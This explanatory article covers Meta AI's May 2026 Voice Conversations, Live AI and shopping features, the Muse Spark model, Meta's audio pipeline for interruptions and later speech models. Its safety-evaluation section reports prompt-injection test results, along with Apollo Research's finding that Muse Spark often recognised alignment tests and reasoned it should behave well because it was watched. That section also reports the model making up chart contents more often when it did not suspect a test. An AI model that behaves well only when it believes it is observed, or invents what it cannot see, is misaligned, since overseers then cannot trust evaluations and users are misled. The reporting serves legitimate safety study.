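# Meta AI's Voice Conversations and Live AI: the Muse Spark rollout of May 2026

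## What Meta announced on 12 May 2026, and the model behind it

Meta's assistant, Meta AI, is available in its own app, on meta.ai, in Meta's social and messaging apps (including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), and on Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley camera glasses. On 12 May 2026, Meta added a voice mode that users can interrupt, a way to ask questions about what their phone camera is showing live, and a product search that covers both local listings on Facebook Marketplace and the wider web. These features run on Muse Spark, a model Meta had released five weeks earlier to replace its Llama models in the assistant.

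Meta added the short announcement to the top of *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the newsroom post that launched the model on 8 April, so that page now contains both the April promises and the May update.

### The update, item by item

Voice Conversations is the spoken mode of the Meta AI app. Users can interrupt the assistant, change the subject, or switch languages mid-conversation. As they talk, the assistant can generate pictures and bring up maps, Reels (Meta's short videos) and other recommendations.

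Speech recognition turns speech into text, and speech synthesis turns text into speech. Latency is the time between the end of the user's speech and the start of the reply. Endpointing is deciding that the user has finished speaking, so that the assistant can answer. A system that waits longer before deciding interrupts less often but feels slower. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time. An assistant that accepts interruptions must keep listening in some form while it speaks, but this alone does not make it full-duplex, and Meta did not use the term in May. Meta promised "faster voice responses" but gave no latency figure or basis for comparison.

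Live AI lets the user point the phone's camera at something and ask about it in real time. Meta's examples are a landmark and a job around the house. 9to5Mac noted that Meta had previously offered the feature only on its glasses.

Meta AI already had a shopping mode in April, which Meta described mainly as a source of ideas from creators and brands on its own apps. In May, Meta added Marketplace listings near the user, which appear beside products from across the internet, with a map of each item's location. Users can narrow the results by price, style or distance. Typing @ and the name of a brand or creator opens that account's public content, and products appear in a scrolling grid.

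Meta was also extending Muse Spark to its glasses and its other apps, and it was testing two small additions. The first, side chat, opens from the Meta AI icon inside a group conversation and answers one member privately, taking the group's discussion into account. The second lets people mention @meta.ai in Threads posts and replies.

| Feature | Product | Country Meta named | Date Meta promised |
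|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Conversations | Meta AI app | None | From 12 May 2026 |
| Live AI on the phone | Meta AI app | None | "Bringing" it to the app; no date |
| Marketplace and web results together | Meta AI, Shopping mode | None | From 12 May 2026 |
| Browsing a brand or creator with @ | Meta AI, Shopping mode | None | From 12 May 2026 |
| Muse Spark on Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses | Glasses | US and Canada | Gradually, "over the next few weeks" |
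| Muse Spark on Meta Ray-Ban Display | Glasses with a screen | None separately | Summer 2026 |
| Muse Spark in Meta AI across other apps | WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, Threads | None | Starting 12 May 2026 |
| Side chats | Group chats | None | In testing; no date |
| @meta.ai mentions | Threads | None | In testing; no date |

The country column is nearly empty because Meta left it so. In April the company had been more specific: the model's Instant and Thinking modes would work everywhere the app and website did, while the new assistant features would start in the United States. The May text neither repeats that limit nor lifts it. Someone in Germany could not have worked out from it whether Voice Conversations would open on their phone that week. (India and South Korea got launches of their own.)

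Press accounts followed Meta's text closely, though not always exactly. In the headline of *Meta's Muse Spark arrives on AI Glasses Gen 1, Ray-Ban Display waits* (2026), Android Central reported the model's arrival on first-generation glasses. Meta named product lines without specifying a generation and described a gradual start, though the article does quote a reply from Meta that names the US and Canada. Android Central also reported that the assistant can fetch relevant information from the web during a conversation. That is plausible, but Meta's own list was images and recommendations "from Reels, maps, and more". longform.social (2026) described live AI as visual recognition through the camera, which slightly understates it, since Meta offered help with the object in view as well as identification.

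### Why Muse Spark replaced Llama

Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that built Muse Spark, was formed in June 2025 and is led by Alexandr Wang. Meta wrote that the division spent the nine months before the launch rebuilding the company's AI systems from scratch. Muse Spark was the first result and was deliberately modest. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was using it to validate an architecture and training method before building larger models in the same family.

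Meta did not say explicitly in April why it was replacing Llama. The closest it came was a comparison in its technical post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Meta trained a series of small models with the new recipe and fitted a scaling law to them (a curve relating performance to the computation used in training). It found that the new recipe needed less than a tenth of the computation that Llama 4 Maverick, the previous model, had required to reach the same performance. Meta measured this itself, and the figure covers only training. It does not include the computation needed to answer questions, which matters more for a free assistant.

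Outside developers could download Llama's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it themselves, but Muse Spark was closed at launch. VentureBeat called it proprietary, and *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treated the launch as a turn away from Meta's open-weights strategy. Meta wrote at the time that it hoped to open-source future versions. According to gen-ai.news' *Welcome Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta released a version with downloadable weights in mid-October, about six months after the launch.

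### What goes in and what comes out

A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, such as text, images and sound. Muse Spark handles text and images, but reports disagreed about what else it accepts and what it produces. According to some, it accepts speech and returns only text, while Fortune wrote that it accepts and produces both text and images.

Meta's April posts do not settle the matter. They describe only visual perception, with examples such as ranking a shelf of airport snacks by protein and labelling the parts of a coffee machine. Some of the demonstrations end in something that looks like an image. In one, the user asks for green and red dots on a photograph of food, with a health score above each dot. But a model can do that by writing the code for a small web page, which is text until a browser draws it. This may explain why the two accounts of the model's output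 differ.

Meta's later product lists give some support to the text-only account. In September, its developer page listed video, images and documents as what Muse Spark perceives, and Meta sold transcription and image generation as separate models, Muse Voice Transcribe and Muse Image. If the assistant is divided the same way, Muse Spark determines the content of the answer, and other components generate the images and speech. This is an inference from a later version than the one Meta AI ran in May, but it fits the usual design of a voice assistant, in which speech recognition comes before the language model and speech synthesis after it.

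### Small, fast, and two speeds of answer

Meta called Muse Spark "small and fast by design". Neither April post gives the model's size, but Meta said more about its speed. Models of this kind write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and each token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and money to generate. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries problems and receives rewards for good attempts, Meta rewarded correct answers but penalized longer reasoning.

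The post gives no formula. The simplest one that would have this effect is

reward = c − λt

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of reasoning tokens, and λ is a small price per token. With λ at 0.00001, to take an invented figure, a right answer after 20,000 tokens earns 0.8 and a right answer after 5,000 earns 0.95, so the shorter route wins whenever it still gets there. Push λ too high and the model stops thinking about problems that need thought.

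Meta observed the effect on some tests, including AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. At first the model improved by thinking for longer. Then the penalty led it to solve the problems with far fewer tokens. After that, its solutions grew longer again and its scores rose further.

The app offers Instant mode for quick answers and Thinking mode for questions that need more reasoning. Meta did not say in May which mode voice conversations use, but the need to avoid long silences suggests something close to Instant. The test scores in Meta's safety report come from Thinking mode, so a person asking the same questions aloud may get weaker answers.

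### Subagents and a family trip to Florida

For harder questions, Meta AI can start several subagents, which are separate runs of the model that work at the same time, each on one part of the task. In Meta's example of planning a family holiday in Florida, one subagent drafts the itinerary, another compares Orlando with the Keys, and a third looks for activities that suit children.

Suppose the jobs take 20, 10 and 15 seconds. Running them one after another takes 45 seconds, while running them at the same time takes 20, the length of the slowest job, plus the time needed to combine the results. Both approaches use about the same amount of computing.

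A model's training data doesn't include this month's ticket prices or current beach closures, so at least two of these jobs need fresh information. Meta's developer page describes the usual remedy, search grounding, in which a developer adds a web search tool to the request so that the model can use live results. Meta did not describe the searching in its Florida example, but judging from the tools it offers elsewhere, the activities subagent would search for, say, aquariums and opening hours, read the results and pass on a short list. Meta AI can also show public posts from people who know the place, which a plain web search lacks.

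Parallel work helps most when the parts of a question are independent, but the parts of the holiday plan in this example are only partly so. The itinerary depends on the choice between Orlando and the Keys, and the subagent drafting it starts before that choice is made. Either it drafts an itinerary for both places or something has to reconcile the pieces at the end. Meta has not shown how the assistant merges the results.

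Contemplating mode, which Meta announced in the same week for gradual release on meta.ai, also runs agents in parallel, but they all work on one hard problem. According to *Life After Llama*, the agents propose solutions, refine them and combine the results. Meta reported that this performed better than a single agent thinking for longer, at comparable latency. Fortune described "contemplating" and "thinking" as one mode, but Meta lists them separately.

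### Launch scores, and the version that is current now

In April 2026, Contemplating mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields, and 38% on FrontierScience Research, a set of scientific research problems. Meta presented these scores as evidence that the model could compete with its rivals' slowest and most careful modes. It also admitted gaps in coding and in long autonomous tasks.

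Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, shows the size of those gaps by comparing the model in Thinking mode with three rivals of that spring. On ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures, Muse Spark scored 87.3, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (77.5) and a little behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (89.9). On MLE-bench, which requires building machine-learning systems for past competitions, it scored 15.8, against 18.6 for GPT-5.4, 40.7 for Gemini and 52.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta added that Gemini and Opus seemed to recall winning solutions in some runs, so part of their lead may come from memory. Muse Spark also trailed Opus on the CyBench hacking exercises, with 65.4% against 93.0%.

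Weakness at machine-learning competitions matters little for an assistant that looks at photographs and answers questions about holidays, but it matters more if Meta wants the same model to carry out tasks for users.

All these figures describe the first version, which Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* calls Muse Spark 1.0. Version 1.1 followed on 9 July, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced major gains in tool and computer use, coding and multimodal understanding. Version 1.2 came next, then 1.3 on 2 September, the newest version as of December 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) lists the first products to offer it as Muse Code, a programming tool, and the Meta Model API, through which developers pay to use Meta's models. The list does not include the Meta AI app, so it is uncertain which version runs the assistant's voice and camera features.

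Spark is also no longer the largest model in the Muse family. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two larger models on 12 October and described plans to use Muse Wonder in Muse, the personal agent app Meta launched in September as a separate product from Meta AI. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), published on 9 November, presents Muse Ember, a smaller model than Spark for cheap, repetitive work such as extracting data from documents.

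### The safety evaluation

Before release, Meta tested whether Muse Spark could help with chemical or biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or escape human control, which it treated as catastrophic risks. It rated the cyberattack and loss-of-control risks "moderate or lower". It could not rule out that the model without safeguards would give real help to someone planning a chemical or biological attack, and it rated that risk as high. It then added safeguards, including training the model to refuse and monitoring for persistent misuse, and judged the remaining risk low enough for release in Meta AI. In tests of the deployed system, the assistant refused 98.0% of the dangerous requests in one biology set, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4.

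Muse Spark did less well on tests of resistance to manipulation. One of these, AgentDojo, tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, in the hope that the model will follow them. The attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark, 3.0% against Gemini and 0.2% against Opus. Meta called the manipulation tests a baseline for future products, since most of the tests assume that the user has connected outside tools, which Meta AI did not then allow. The caveat is fair, but a shopping search that reads listings written by strangers comes at least somewhat closer to those conditions.

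Meta also brought in Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The main finding, given in an entry of 26 May on Apollo's *Scheming research* page, was that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed to date. In its written reasoning, the model often identified a scenario as an alignment test, sometimes mentioned Apollo by name, and concluded that it should behave well because this was a test. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weaker evidence of how it behaves with ordinary users.

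Meta followed up by sorting the model's answers by whether its reasoning included any suspicion of being tested. Such suspicion appeared in an average of 17.6% of samples for published benchmarks and 1.0% for Meta's unpublished ones, possibly because the training data included discussions of the public tests. In three of 20 alignment evaluations, the answers with suspicion differed significantly from the rest. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities, and Meta did not delay the release. It acknowledged that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it, and that something else might explain both the suspicion and the difference in behaviour.

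One of those three evaluations is directly relevant to a camera assistant. Meta asked the model about charts without including the image, to test whether it would report that it could not see one or make something up. It made something up 14% of the time when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 32% when it showed none.

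## Voice Conversations: how the assistant handles interruptions and turns

Voice Conversations lets users switch topics and languages and call up pictures, Reels and maps as they talk. Letting them interrupt is the hard part, because the app has to keep its microphone open while the phone's loudspeaker plays a reply, and distinguish the user's voice from the reply, the television and other people in the room. If the app is too sensitive, a voice on television can cut off the reply, and if it is not sensitive enough, users may have to shout to interrupt.

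Meta did not explain in May how the assistant handles interruptions and turns. But its engineers had published a fairly detailed account of Meta AI's audio system seven months earlier, and that account shows how such a feature can work.

### The earlier voice modes

Meta AI's first voice mode reached users in autumn 2024, with a choice of voices that included Judi Dench and Kristen Bell. As Ryan Morrison explained in Tom's Guide's *I just had a conversation with Meta AI Voice*, the assistant turned the user's speech into text, wrote a reply and read it aloud. The transcription kept only the words, so the assistant could not react to the user's tone. Morrison found it somewhat more robotic than ChatGPT's Advanced Voice, which worked on speech directly. The app also showed its text on the screen, with "rap" written as "wrap". But he could interrupt the assistant every time he tried, and he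 thought it handled interruptions better than Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini Live.

The simple way to allow interruptions in a system like this, which engineers call barge-in, is to run a speech detector during the reply and stop playback when it detects speech. The weakness of this method is that any speech will stop the reply, including speech from a television.

In April 2025 Meta launched the standalone Meta AI app, which then ran on Llama 4, with an ordinary voice mode and an experimental full-duplex demo that users could switch on and off (Meta, 2025). Meta had trained the demo on conversational dialogue, and it generated speech directly instead of reading out a written answer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces standalone AI app for personalized assistance* (2025) compared the effect to a phone call, because the assistant kept listening while it spoke. Beebom's *The New Meta AI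 App Takes On ChatGPT with a Social Feed* quoted a description that promised "dynamic turn-taking, overlapping speech, and backchanneling". Backchannels are the small noises, such as "mm-hm", that people make to show they are listening. According to a Meta help page, the demo also added pauses and filler words to its replies.

The demo had no access to the web or to real-time information, and Meta warned on its help page that it might not generate images, remember details about the user or personalise its answers. Make Tech Easier told readers to expect mistakes and slower responses. At first, Meta offered both voice modes only in the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

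In 2025, users had to choose between a mode that conversed more naturally and a mode that could do more. By Meta's description, Voice Conversations removes much of that choice, since it supports interruptions as well as images and maps. Meta has not said whether it did this by giving tools to a model that generates speech directly or by making the older speech-to-text-to-speech pipeline much better at handling interruptions.

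### Catching the first words

Meta described the audio system in *Advances in Audio Real-time Communication for Natural and Interactive Conversational AI*, dated 16 October 2025. It wrote that it had already brought the work to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Meta AI.

The engineers wanted to stop the assistant from responding to background noise, side conversations and its own echo. They had trained the language model on recordings with added noise, overlapping speech and echo, so that it would learn to ignore them. That helped, but when one large model does everything, failures are hard to trace and slow to fix. So they also put a series of small modules in front of the model that they could inspect and adjust separately.

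The first problem arises before the conversation has properly started. When one person phones another, ringing covers the time it takes to connect. People who press a button to talk to an assistant tend to start talking at once, and if the connection is not open yet, their first words disappear. "Don't add garlic" could become "add garlic". Meta's app therefore starts recording as soon as the user presses the button and stores the sound until the connection opens. Then it sends the stored sound in a burst, faster than the normal 50 packets per second. (At that rate, each packet holds 20 milliseconds of sound.)

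The burst matters because otherwise the server would never catch up. Suppose the connection takes 0.8 seconds, so that 40 packets are waiting when it opens. If the phone sends 50 packets per second, new packets join the queue as fast as old ones leave it, and the server stays 0.8 seconds behind for as long as the user keeps talking. If the phone sends 150 per second, the queue shrinks by 100 per second and is empty after 0.4 seconds. In general,

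catch-up time = 50d / (r − 50)

where d is the connection delay in seconds and r is the number of packets sent per second. Meta did not publish its values for either.

Packets also arrive unevenly, and some go missing. A jitter buffer smooths this out by holding packets briefly. On an ordinary call, it has to release sound at a steady pace because people find gaps hard to follow. A language model does not need steady pacing, but a missing syllable can change how it interprets a sentence. Meta therefore tuned the buffer to recover lost packets while keeping the delay short.

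### Near voices and far ones

The next module, which Meta calls the voice clarity detector, estimates whether a voice is close to the device. It is the first step in filtering out televisions and conversations across the room. It works with a neural network that removes noise, and measures three features of each frame, a very short slice of sound.

Energy is the overall power of the sound. It is not enough by itself, since a loud television can have more energy than a quiet user's voice.

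The spectral centroid is the average frequency, weighted by how strong each frequency is:

centroid = Σ f·A(f) / Σ A(f)

where A(f) is the strength of the sound at frequency f. A sound with equal strength at 500 and 1,500 hertz has a centroid of 1,000. If the upper part loses half its strength, the centroid falls to about 833. Sound that has crossed a furnished room has often lost some of its high frequencies, so distant voices tend to have lower centroids.

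Clarity is the ratio of sound that comes straight from its source to sound that bounces off the walls first. Reverberation adds delayed, smeared copies of a sound to the original, and Meta estimates the ratio by analysing how similar the signal is to itself. A person holding the phone scores higher than a television across the room, even if the television is loud.

From the first 0.5 seconds of speech it detects, the system builds a profile of the main speaker's values on these features. Meta describes the profile as a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the typical values as one or more clouds of points:

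p(x) = Σ wₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here x is the set of three measurements for a frame, each N is a bell-shaped distribution with centre μₖ and spread Σₖ, and wₖ is that distribution's share of the total. If p(x) is high, the frame probably comes from the main speaker. If it is very low, the system can filter the frame out.

Elsewhere in the same post, Meta calls the profile a "simple multivariate Gaussian model", which would mean a single cloud. That may be closer to what the system does in practice, because half a second contains only 25 frames if each lasts 20 milliseconds. One cloud in three dimensions requires nine numbers (three for the centre and six for the spread), while two clouds require 19, which is a lot to estimate from so few frames.

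The short training period creates a risk that Meta does not discuss. If the microphone picks up a television before the user speaks, the profile could describe the television instead of the user. This is less likely because most people speak soon after pressing the button, but the system can also run in hands-free conversations with longer silences.

A profile can go out of date as well, for example when the user switches from the phone's microphone to a headset. To catch this, Meta monitors clarity with a one-sided cumulative sum test, known as CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they amount to a real change. A standard version that looks for a fall in clarity is

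Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + m − cₜ − k)

where m is the usual clarity, cₜ is the clarity of the current frame and k is a small allowance for normal variation. When S passes a threshold, the system learns a new profile.

In an invented example, the usual clarity is 0.8, the allowance is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.5. A cough that lowers clarity to 0.5 for one frame raises S to 0.25, which is below the threshold, and five normal frames bring it back to zero. If a new microphone lowers clarity to 0.6 and it stays there, S rises by 0.15 per frame and passes the threshold on the fourth.

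Meta presumably has a rule to keep the system from reacting to a television, but doesn't describe it in the post. If the user goes quiet while a newsreader keeps talking, clarity also drops and stays low. The system could count only frames that match the current profile, but then it might reject everything from a new microphone and never relearn.

### Following one speaker

When a child is standing next to the user, the assistant can't rely on distance to tell their voices apart. Meta therefore has a module called primary speaker segmentation, which tracks who is speaking when, a task known as speaker diarization. The module works during the conversation and learns the voices as it goes, whereas many diarization systems need a lot of computing power, work only on finished recordings or require people to record a voice sample in advance.

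It converts the frames that have passed the near and far test into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact description of the shape of a sound's spectrum on a scale that resembles human hearing. A small time-delay neural network then looks for patterns over short and long stretches of sound. The network is causal, meaning it uses only sound that has already arrived, so it does not have to wait for the rest of the sentence.

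The next step, which Meta calls iterative peeling, turns these patterns into speaker embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for the same voice and far apart for different voices. The module extracts one speaker at a time, which gives it a way to handle two people talking at once. Meta trained the network on three tasks together, detecting changes of speaker, producing clean embeddings and handling mixed voices.

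The system at first treats an unfamiliar voice as only a possible new speaker, and it merges two entries that turn out to belong to the same person. On weaker hardware, it can switch to simpler signal processing without the neural network. When several people are talking to the device, the app can ask the user whether to include the others.

Meta published a recording of two real Meta AI calls with a loud television in the background. The television interrupted the assistant when primary speaker segmentation was off, but the assistant kept talking when it was on. The module includes both a neural network and a near and far detector, so the recording shows that the combination can work but not how much the neural network contributed.

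### The assistant's own voice

The loudest voice near the microphone is often the assistant's own, coming from a loudspeaker a few centimetres away. In another pair of recordings from Meta, the assistant without echo control is interrupted by its own echo and then replies to it.

Echo cancellation on the phone takes advantage of the fact that the phone knows what it is playing. It estimates how that sound will return to the microphone and subtracts the estimate:

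cleaned(n) = microphone(n) − Σ hₖ · played(n − k)

The values hₖ describe the sound's path from the loudspeaker to the microphone, including reflections. The phone has to keep updating them because the path changes when people move their phones.

Echo cancellation is much harder during double-talk, when the user and the assistant speak at the same time, as happens when the user interrupts. The canceller can treat the user's voice as leftover echo and damage the words the assistant needs to hear. On a call between two people, even a faint echo is annoying, so engineers remove echo aggressively. Meta accepted a little leftover echo to keep the user's words intact.

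The server handles any remaining echo. It runs primary speaker segmentation once on the microphone audio and once on the assistant's synthetic speech. When the two match, the system treats the sound as echo and blocks it. Another filter also suppresses echo separately in different frequency bands. Meta aligned those bands with the language model's audio input format to minimize interference with recognition.

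### Knowing when the user has finished

The semantic endpointer uses the meaning of the words and the user's speaking habits to judge whether a turn is over, whereas a simple timer treats all pauses alike. After "Book a table for", a second of silence probably means the user is thinking, so the assistant can wait. After "What time is it?", waiting would only delay the answer, so the assistant can respond quickly. The endpointer prevents the assistant from talking over people who pause, which is the opposite of the problem the other modules address.

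Changing languages is probably harder for the endpointer than for the other modules, because the signs that a sentence is complete depend on the language, while distance, echo and the sound of a person's voice don't depend on it much. In German, for instance, the main verb may not come until the end. Meta's post does not mention switching languages or give the endpointer's waiting times.

### An interruption with the television on

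Suppose someone is cooking with their phone on the counter and the news on across the room. They ask for a risotto recipe, and while the assistant is reading out the ingredients, they say, "Wait, I don't have any mushrooms." The connection is already open, and the system has built a profile of the cook's voice from the original question.

If a cook says "Wait" while the assistant is reading out "two hundred grams of" and a newsreader is talking in the background, the microphone picks up all three voices. The phone's echo canceller removes most of the assistant's speech. Because Meta tuned the canceller for double-talk, when the user and the assistant speak at the same time, "Wait" gets through, along with a faint remnant of the assistant's words.

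The phone sends this mixture to the server in packets. If the packet with the start of "Wait" goes missing, the jitter buffer allows a little time to recover it.

The near and far detector runs next. Between the cook's words, it picks up only the newsreader, whose speech has bounced around the room. These frames have low clarity and don't fit the profile, so the system drops them. While the cook is talking, the frames contain both voices. They pass because the cook is much closer and dominates the measurements, but they still contain some of the news.

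Primary speaker segmentation separates the voices in those frames and matches one of them to the person who asked for the recipe. It also recognises what is left of "two hundred grams of" as the assistant's synthetic voice, so the server can block it. The band-by-band filter reduces any echo that remains.

Once the system has established that the speech is close by, belongs to the right person and is not an echo, it has good reason to stop the reply. Meta does not describe how it does this. At a minimum, the server has to stop producing speech, and the phone has to discard any speech it has received but not yet played. Otherwise the assistant would keep listing ingredients until the phone ran out of audio.

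The endpointer then waits for the rest of the sentence. "Wait" could be a complete request, but "Wait, I don't have any" is clearly unfinished. When the user says "mushrooms", the endpointer ends the turn and the language model can suggest a substitute.

Suppose the cook had only murmured "okay, rice, stock" while following along, and wanted the assistant to continue. The murmur would still pass all the acoustic checks, because it is close by, in the right voice and not an echo. To handle this correctly, the system would have to judge whether the cook wants a turn. Meta describes the endpointer as detecting only the end of a turn, so the October system may well have stopped too easily in cases like this.

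### The reported improvement

Meta reported that, in internal tests with noise and competing speech, the system achieved "a >50% reduction in certain 'AI replied to the wrong thing' categories". Meta did not describe the test set, name the comparison system or give the error rates before and after.

Without those rates, a 55% reduction could mean very different things. If a television used to interrupt the assistant 20 times an hour and now does so nine times, the assistant is still barely usable in that room. If interruptions fell from two an hour to 0.9, many people would consider the problem nearly solved. It also matters what Meta compared the system with, because improving on an assistant with no echo control is much easier than improving on the version Meta's users already had.

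Meta also did not report how often the assistant ignores the user. With a stricter filter, the assistant responds less often to the television, but it may also ignore the user more often, especially if they speak softly or walk away from the phone. A reduction in wrong replies is therefore not enough to judge the system. That would require figures for how often it stopped for the wrong sound, how often it failed to stop for the user and how long it took to stop when it should.

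Meta also listed lower perceived latency, again without numbers, and greater capacity, because the language model no longer processes sound that the modules filter out. It added that results vary with the device, the room and the playback volume. The design makes an improvement quite believable, and the recordings support it, but its size is unknown.

### Does Voice Conversations use this system?

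Meta has not said whether the new voice features use the audio system described in the October post, which came out about six months before Muse Spark. In the May announcement, Meta credits Muse Spark for the features and does not mention the audio system.

There are some reasons to think that Meta kept the October system. It was already running in the Meta AI app. Its modules sit in front of the language model, so Meta could replace Llama with Muse Spark without rebuilding most of them, although it might have had to adjust the echo filter, which follows the model's input format. That filter suggests that the language model in the October system received sound directly, not just a transcript. A separate speech synthesiser produced the replies. *Life After Llama* describes a similar arrangement for Muse Spark, which takes in speech but produces only text.

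However, Meta's nine-month rebuild of its AI systems began around July 2025, so the engineers published their post partway through it, and Meta may have replaced their work before May. Meta was also working on other designs. 9to5Mac reported that Muse Voice Transcribe, a speech model from September 2026, can separate speakers and detect when someone has finished talking. The October system used separate modules for these two tasks.

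Voice Conversations probably launched with some version of the October system and a new language model, Muse Spark. If so, the "faster voice responses" that Meta promised could have come largely from Muse Spark being small and fast.

### Looking things up while the user is talking

Maps and recommendations require a tool call, a request from the model to another service such as a search engine. A few seconds of searching hardly matters in a typed chat but leaves an awkward silence in a spoken conversation.

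An assistant can shorten the silence by starting to search before the user has finished speaking. Arora, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University in *Stream RAG*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up information and uses it to write an answer. The researchers converted questions from an existing test into 1,862 synthetic recordings and 618 recordings of human speakers, and gave the models access to web pages and a database of facts.

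The simpler of the two methods tested divides the user's speech into blocks and sends a new search after each one. When the user stops, the system compares the early searches with the final one. If an early search found the same top five web pages and the same database results, the system uses it and cancels the later ones. This method needs no extra training, but it runs many useless searches.

In the other method, the model learns when to search. After each block, it either produces a new query or signals that the current one is still good enough. A new query cancels the old search, so only one search runs at a time. If a user says "Find me a café near the station that's open on Sunday", the model might search after "station" and again after "Sunday".

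Early guesses can go wrong. When asked "Who founded Rare Beauty in 2019?", a model misheard the beginning and searched for the founder of Red Bull. It then signalled that it needed no new query, so it never searched for the right company. To correct this, the researchers included a wrong previous query in 10% of the training examples and trained the model to search again. Without this step, the accuracy of its written answers fell from 39.8% to 36.5%.

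The table shows the spoken results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using the method in which the model chooses when to search. The delay is the time until the first piece of the reply.

| Setting | Correct, synthetic voices | Correct, human voices | Delay, synthetic voices | Delay, human voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 11.1% | 13.1% | 1.34 s | 1.24 s |
| Search after the user finishes | 26.3% | 26.9% | 5.90 s | 5.40 s |
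| Search during speech, with extra training | 34.2% | 37.4% | 5.32 s | 3.60 s |

Searching early cut the delay by about a tenth with synthetic voices and a third with human ones. The difference comes partly from endpointing, which is detecting when the speaker has finished. Human recordings often end in silence, and a system that searches early can use that time. Even so, 3.6 seconds is a long pause in a conversation.

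The early start made the answers faster, but the rise in accuracy came from training the model to use search. When Arora and colleagues gave the same model ordinary search training without the early start, it reached 34.9% on the synthetic voices, slightly more than the 34.2% in the table.

Given search results but before the extra training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 39.6% of the questions correctly in writing and 26.3% in speech. It reached 33.8% when it wrote the answer first and then spoke it. The researchers attributed much of the remaining gap to unusual names, which the model had trouble saying. If Meta's own models had the same weakness, that would help explain why its 2025 full-duplex demo had no web access. It would also favour a text-first design over a full-duplex one for an assistant that reads out the names of restaurants and shops.

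Voice Conversations may use something like this, but that is an inference. Arora and colleagues did not test Muse Spark, and Meta has not connected their method to the product. They noted that the method could work in systems that pass speech through text. It would also suit a user who changes the subject, since a new query already cancels the old search. Meta would have to limit it to requests that do no harm if the guess is wrong. Generating a picture from half a sentence would waste considerably more computing than looking up a café too early.

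The assistant can also keep talking while it waits. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* describes a voice model that continues the conversation while a second model searches in the background. The screen makes this easier for Meta AI, which could start a spoken answer about beaches near Lisbon and show the map a few seconds later.

### What testers have found

No reviewer seems to have published a hands-on test of Voice Conversations that involved interrupting it, changing languages or using it in a noisy room. The launch coverage has little evidence on these points. Hall, in *Meta AI app enhanced with new features using Muse Spark*, quoted Meta's description and did not report trying the feature himself. Later articles about talking to "Muse" can be misleading. For example, Gangwar (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*, covered a November feature in the separate Muse app,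 which uses a different speech system.

The nearest thing to a test is *I almost ignored this voice assistant*, a comparison with Gemini Live that Amanda Caswell wrote for Tom's Guide soon after the Meta AI app came out in 2025. On her iPhone, she asked both assistants aloud for a dinner idea, a cheap way to celebrate the end of the school year, summer reading, the news and a joke. Meta AI won four of the five rounds. It offered more ideas at the start and picked up a breaking news story that Gemini Live missed. Since the full-duplex demo could not get current news, she was probably using the ordinary voice mode.

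When Caswell asked for reading recommendations and mentioned that she liked the novelist Emily Henry, she said Meta AI "kept interrupting me", repeatedly saying "Happy to help!" while she was still talking. It recommended Henry's own books, which she had already read, and she needed more prompting and many pauses to get anything useful. This looks like an endpointing failure, in which the assistant treated each short pause as the end of her turn. A semantic endpointer should prevent this, and Meta described one a few months later, but nobody has publicly repeated her test on the May version.

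Caswell ran into one more problem, which better listening would not necessarily fix. When she closed the app, Meta AI kept talking.

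## Muse Voice Transcribe and Muse Realtime Voice: Meta's later speech models

On 1 September 2026, less than four months after it announced Voice Conversations, Meta launched Muse Voice Transcribe, a model that handles much of the listening in such a feature. It turns speech into text while the person is still talking, labels who is speaking and detects when they have finished. On 5 November, Meta released Muse Realtime Voice, which produces the spoken reply, and Muse Realtime Avatar, which produces an animated face to go with it.

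Meta launched the November models in Muse, the personal agent app, rather than in Meta AI. This is easy to miss because Meta also describes the feature in the Muse app as voice conversations.

### Three jobs in one model

Van Weelie (2026) explained in *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe* that most voice products use one system to transcribe speech, a second to identify who spoke and a third to decide when the speaker has finished. Each hand-off adds delay and another possible point of failure. Muse Voice Transcribe does all three jobs in a single pass.

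In a chain of separate systems, a transcriber produces timestamped words, a speaker detector labels stretches of time by speaker, and other software matches the two. For example, one diner asks, "Shall we get the fish?" and another answers, "No, the lamb." If the speaker detector places the change of voice a quarter of a second late, "No" is assigned to the first diner, who then seems to be answering their own question. A model that produces words and speaker labels together avoids this mismatch, though it can still confuse two similar voices.

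Endpointing can benefit too, since a model that has just written six digits of a phone number has some evidence that more are coming.

If the new model cuts people off halfway through phone numbers, Meta may have to retrain it and then check that the retraining has not made its transcription worse. Meta used separate modules in the audio system it described in October 2025 to avoid this problem.

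The model can tell apart more than 20 voices in a recording and handle audio longer than an hour, according to 9to5Mac. Meta trained it on more than 70 languages and had validated 25 of them at launch, including five Indian languages. It also supports code-switching (changing languages within a conversation or sentence).

Developers can guide the transcription by giving the model the expected language, keywords or context. A company might supply its product names to keep the model from replacing an unusual name with a common word that sounds similar. In Meta's earlier search experiments, this kind of error changed "Rare Beauty" to "Red Bull".

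### Listening in steps of 80 milliseconds

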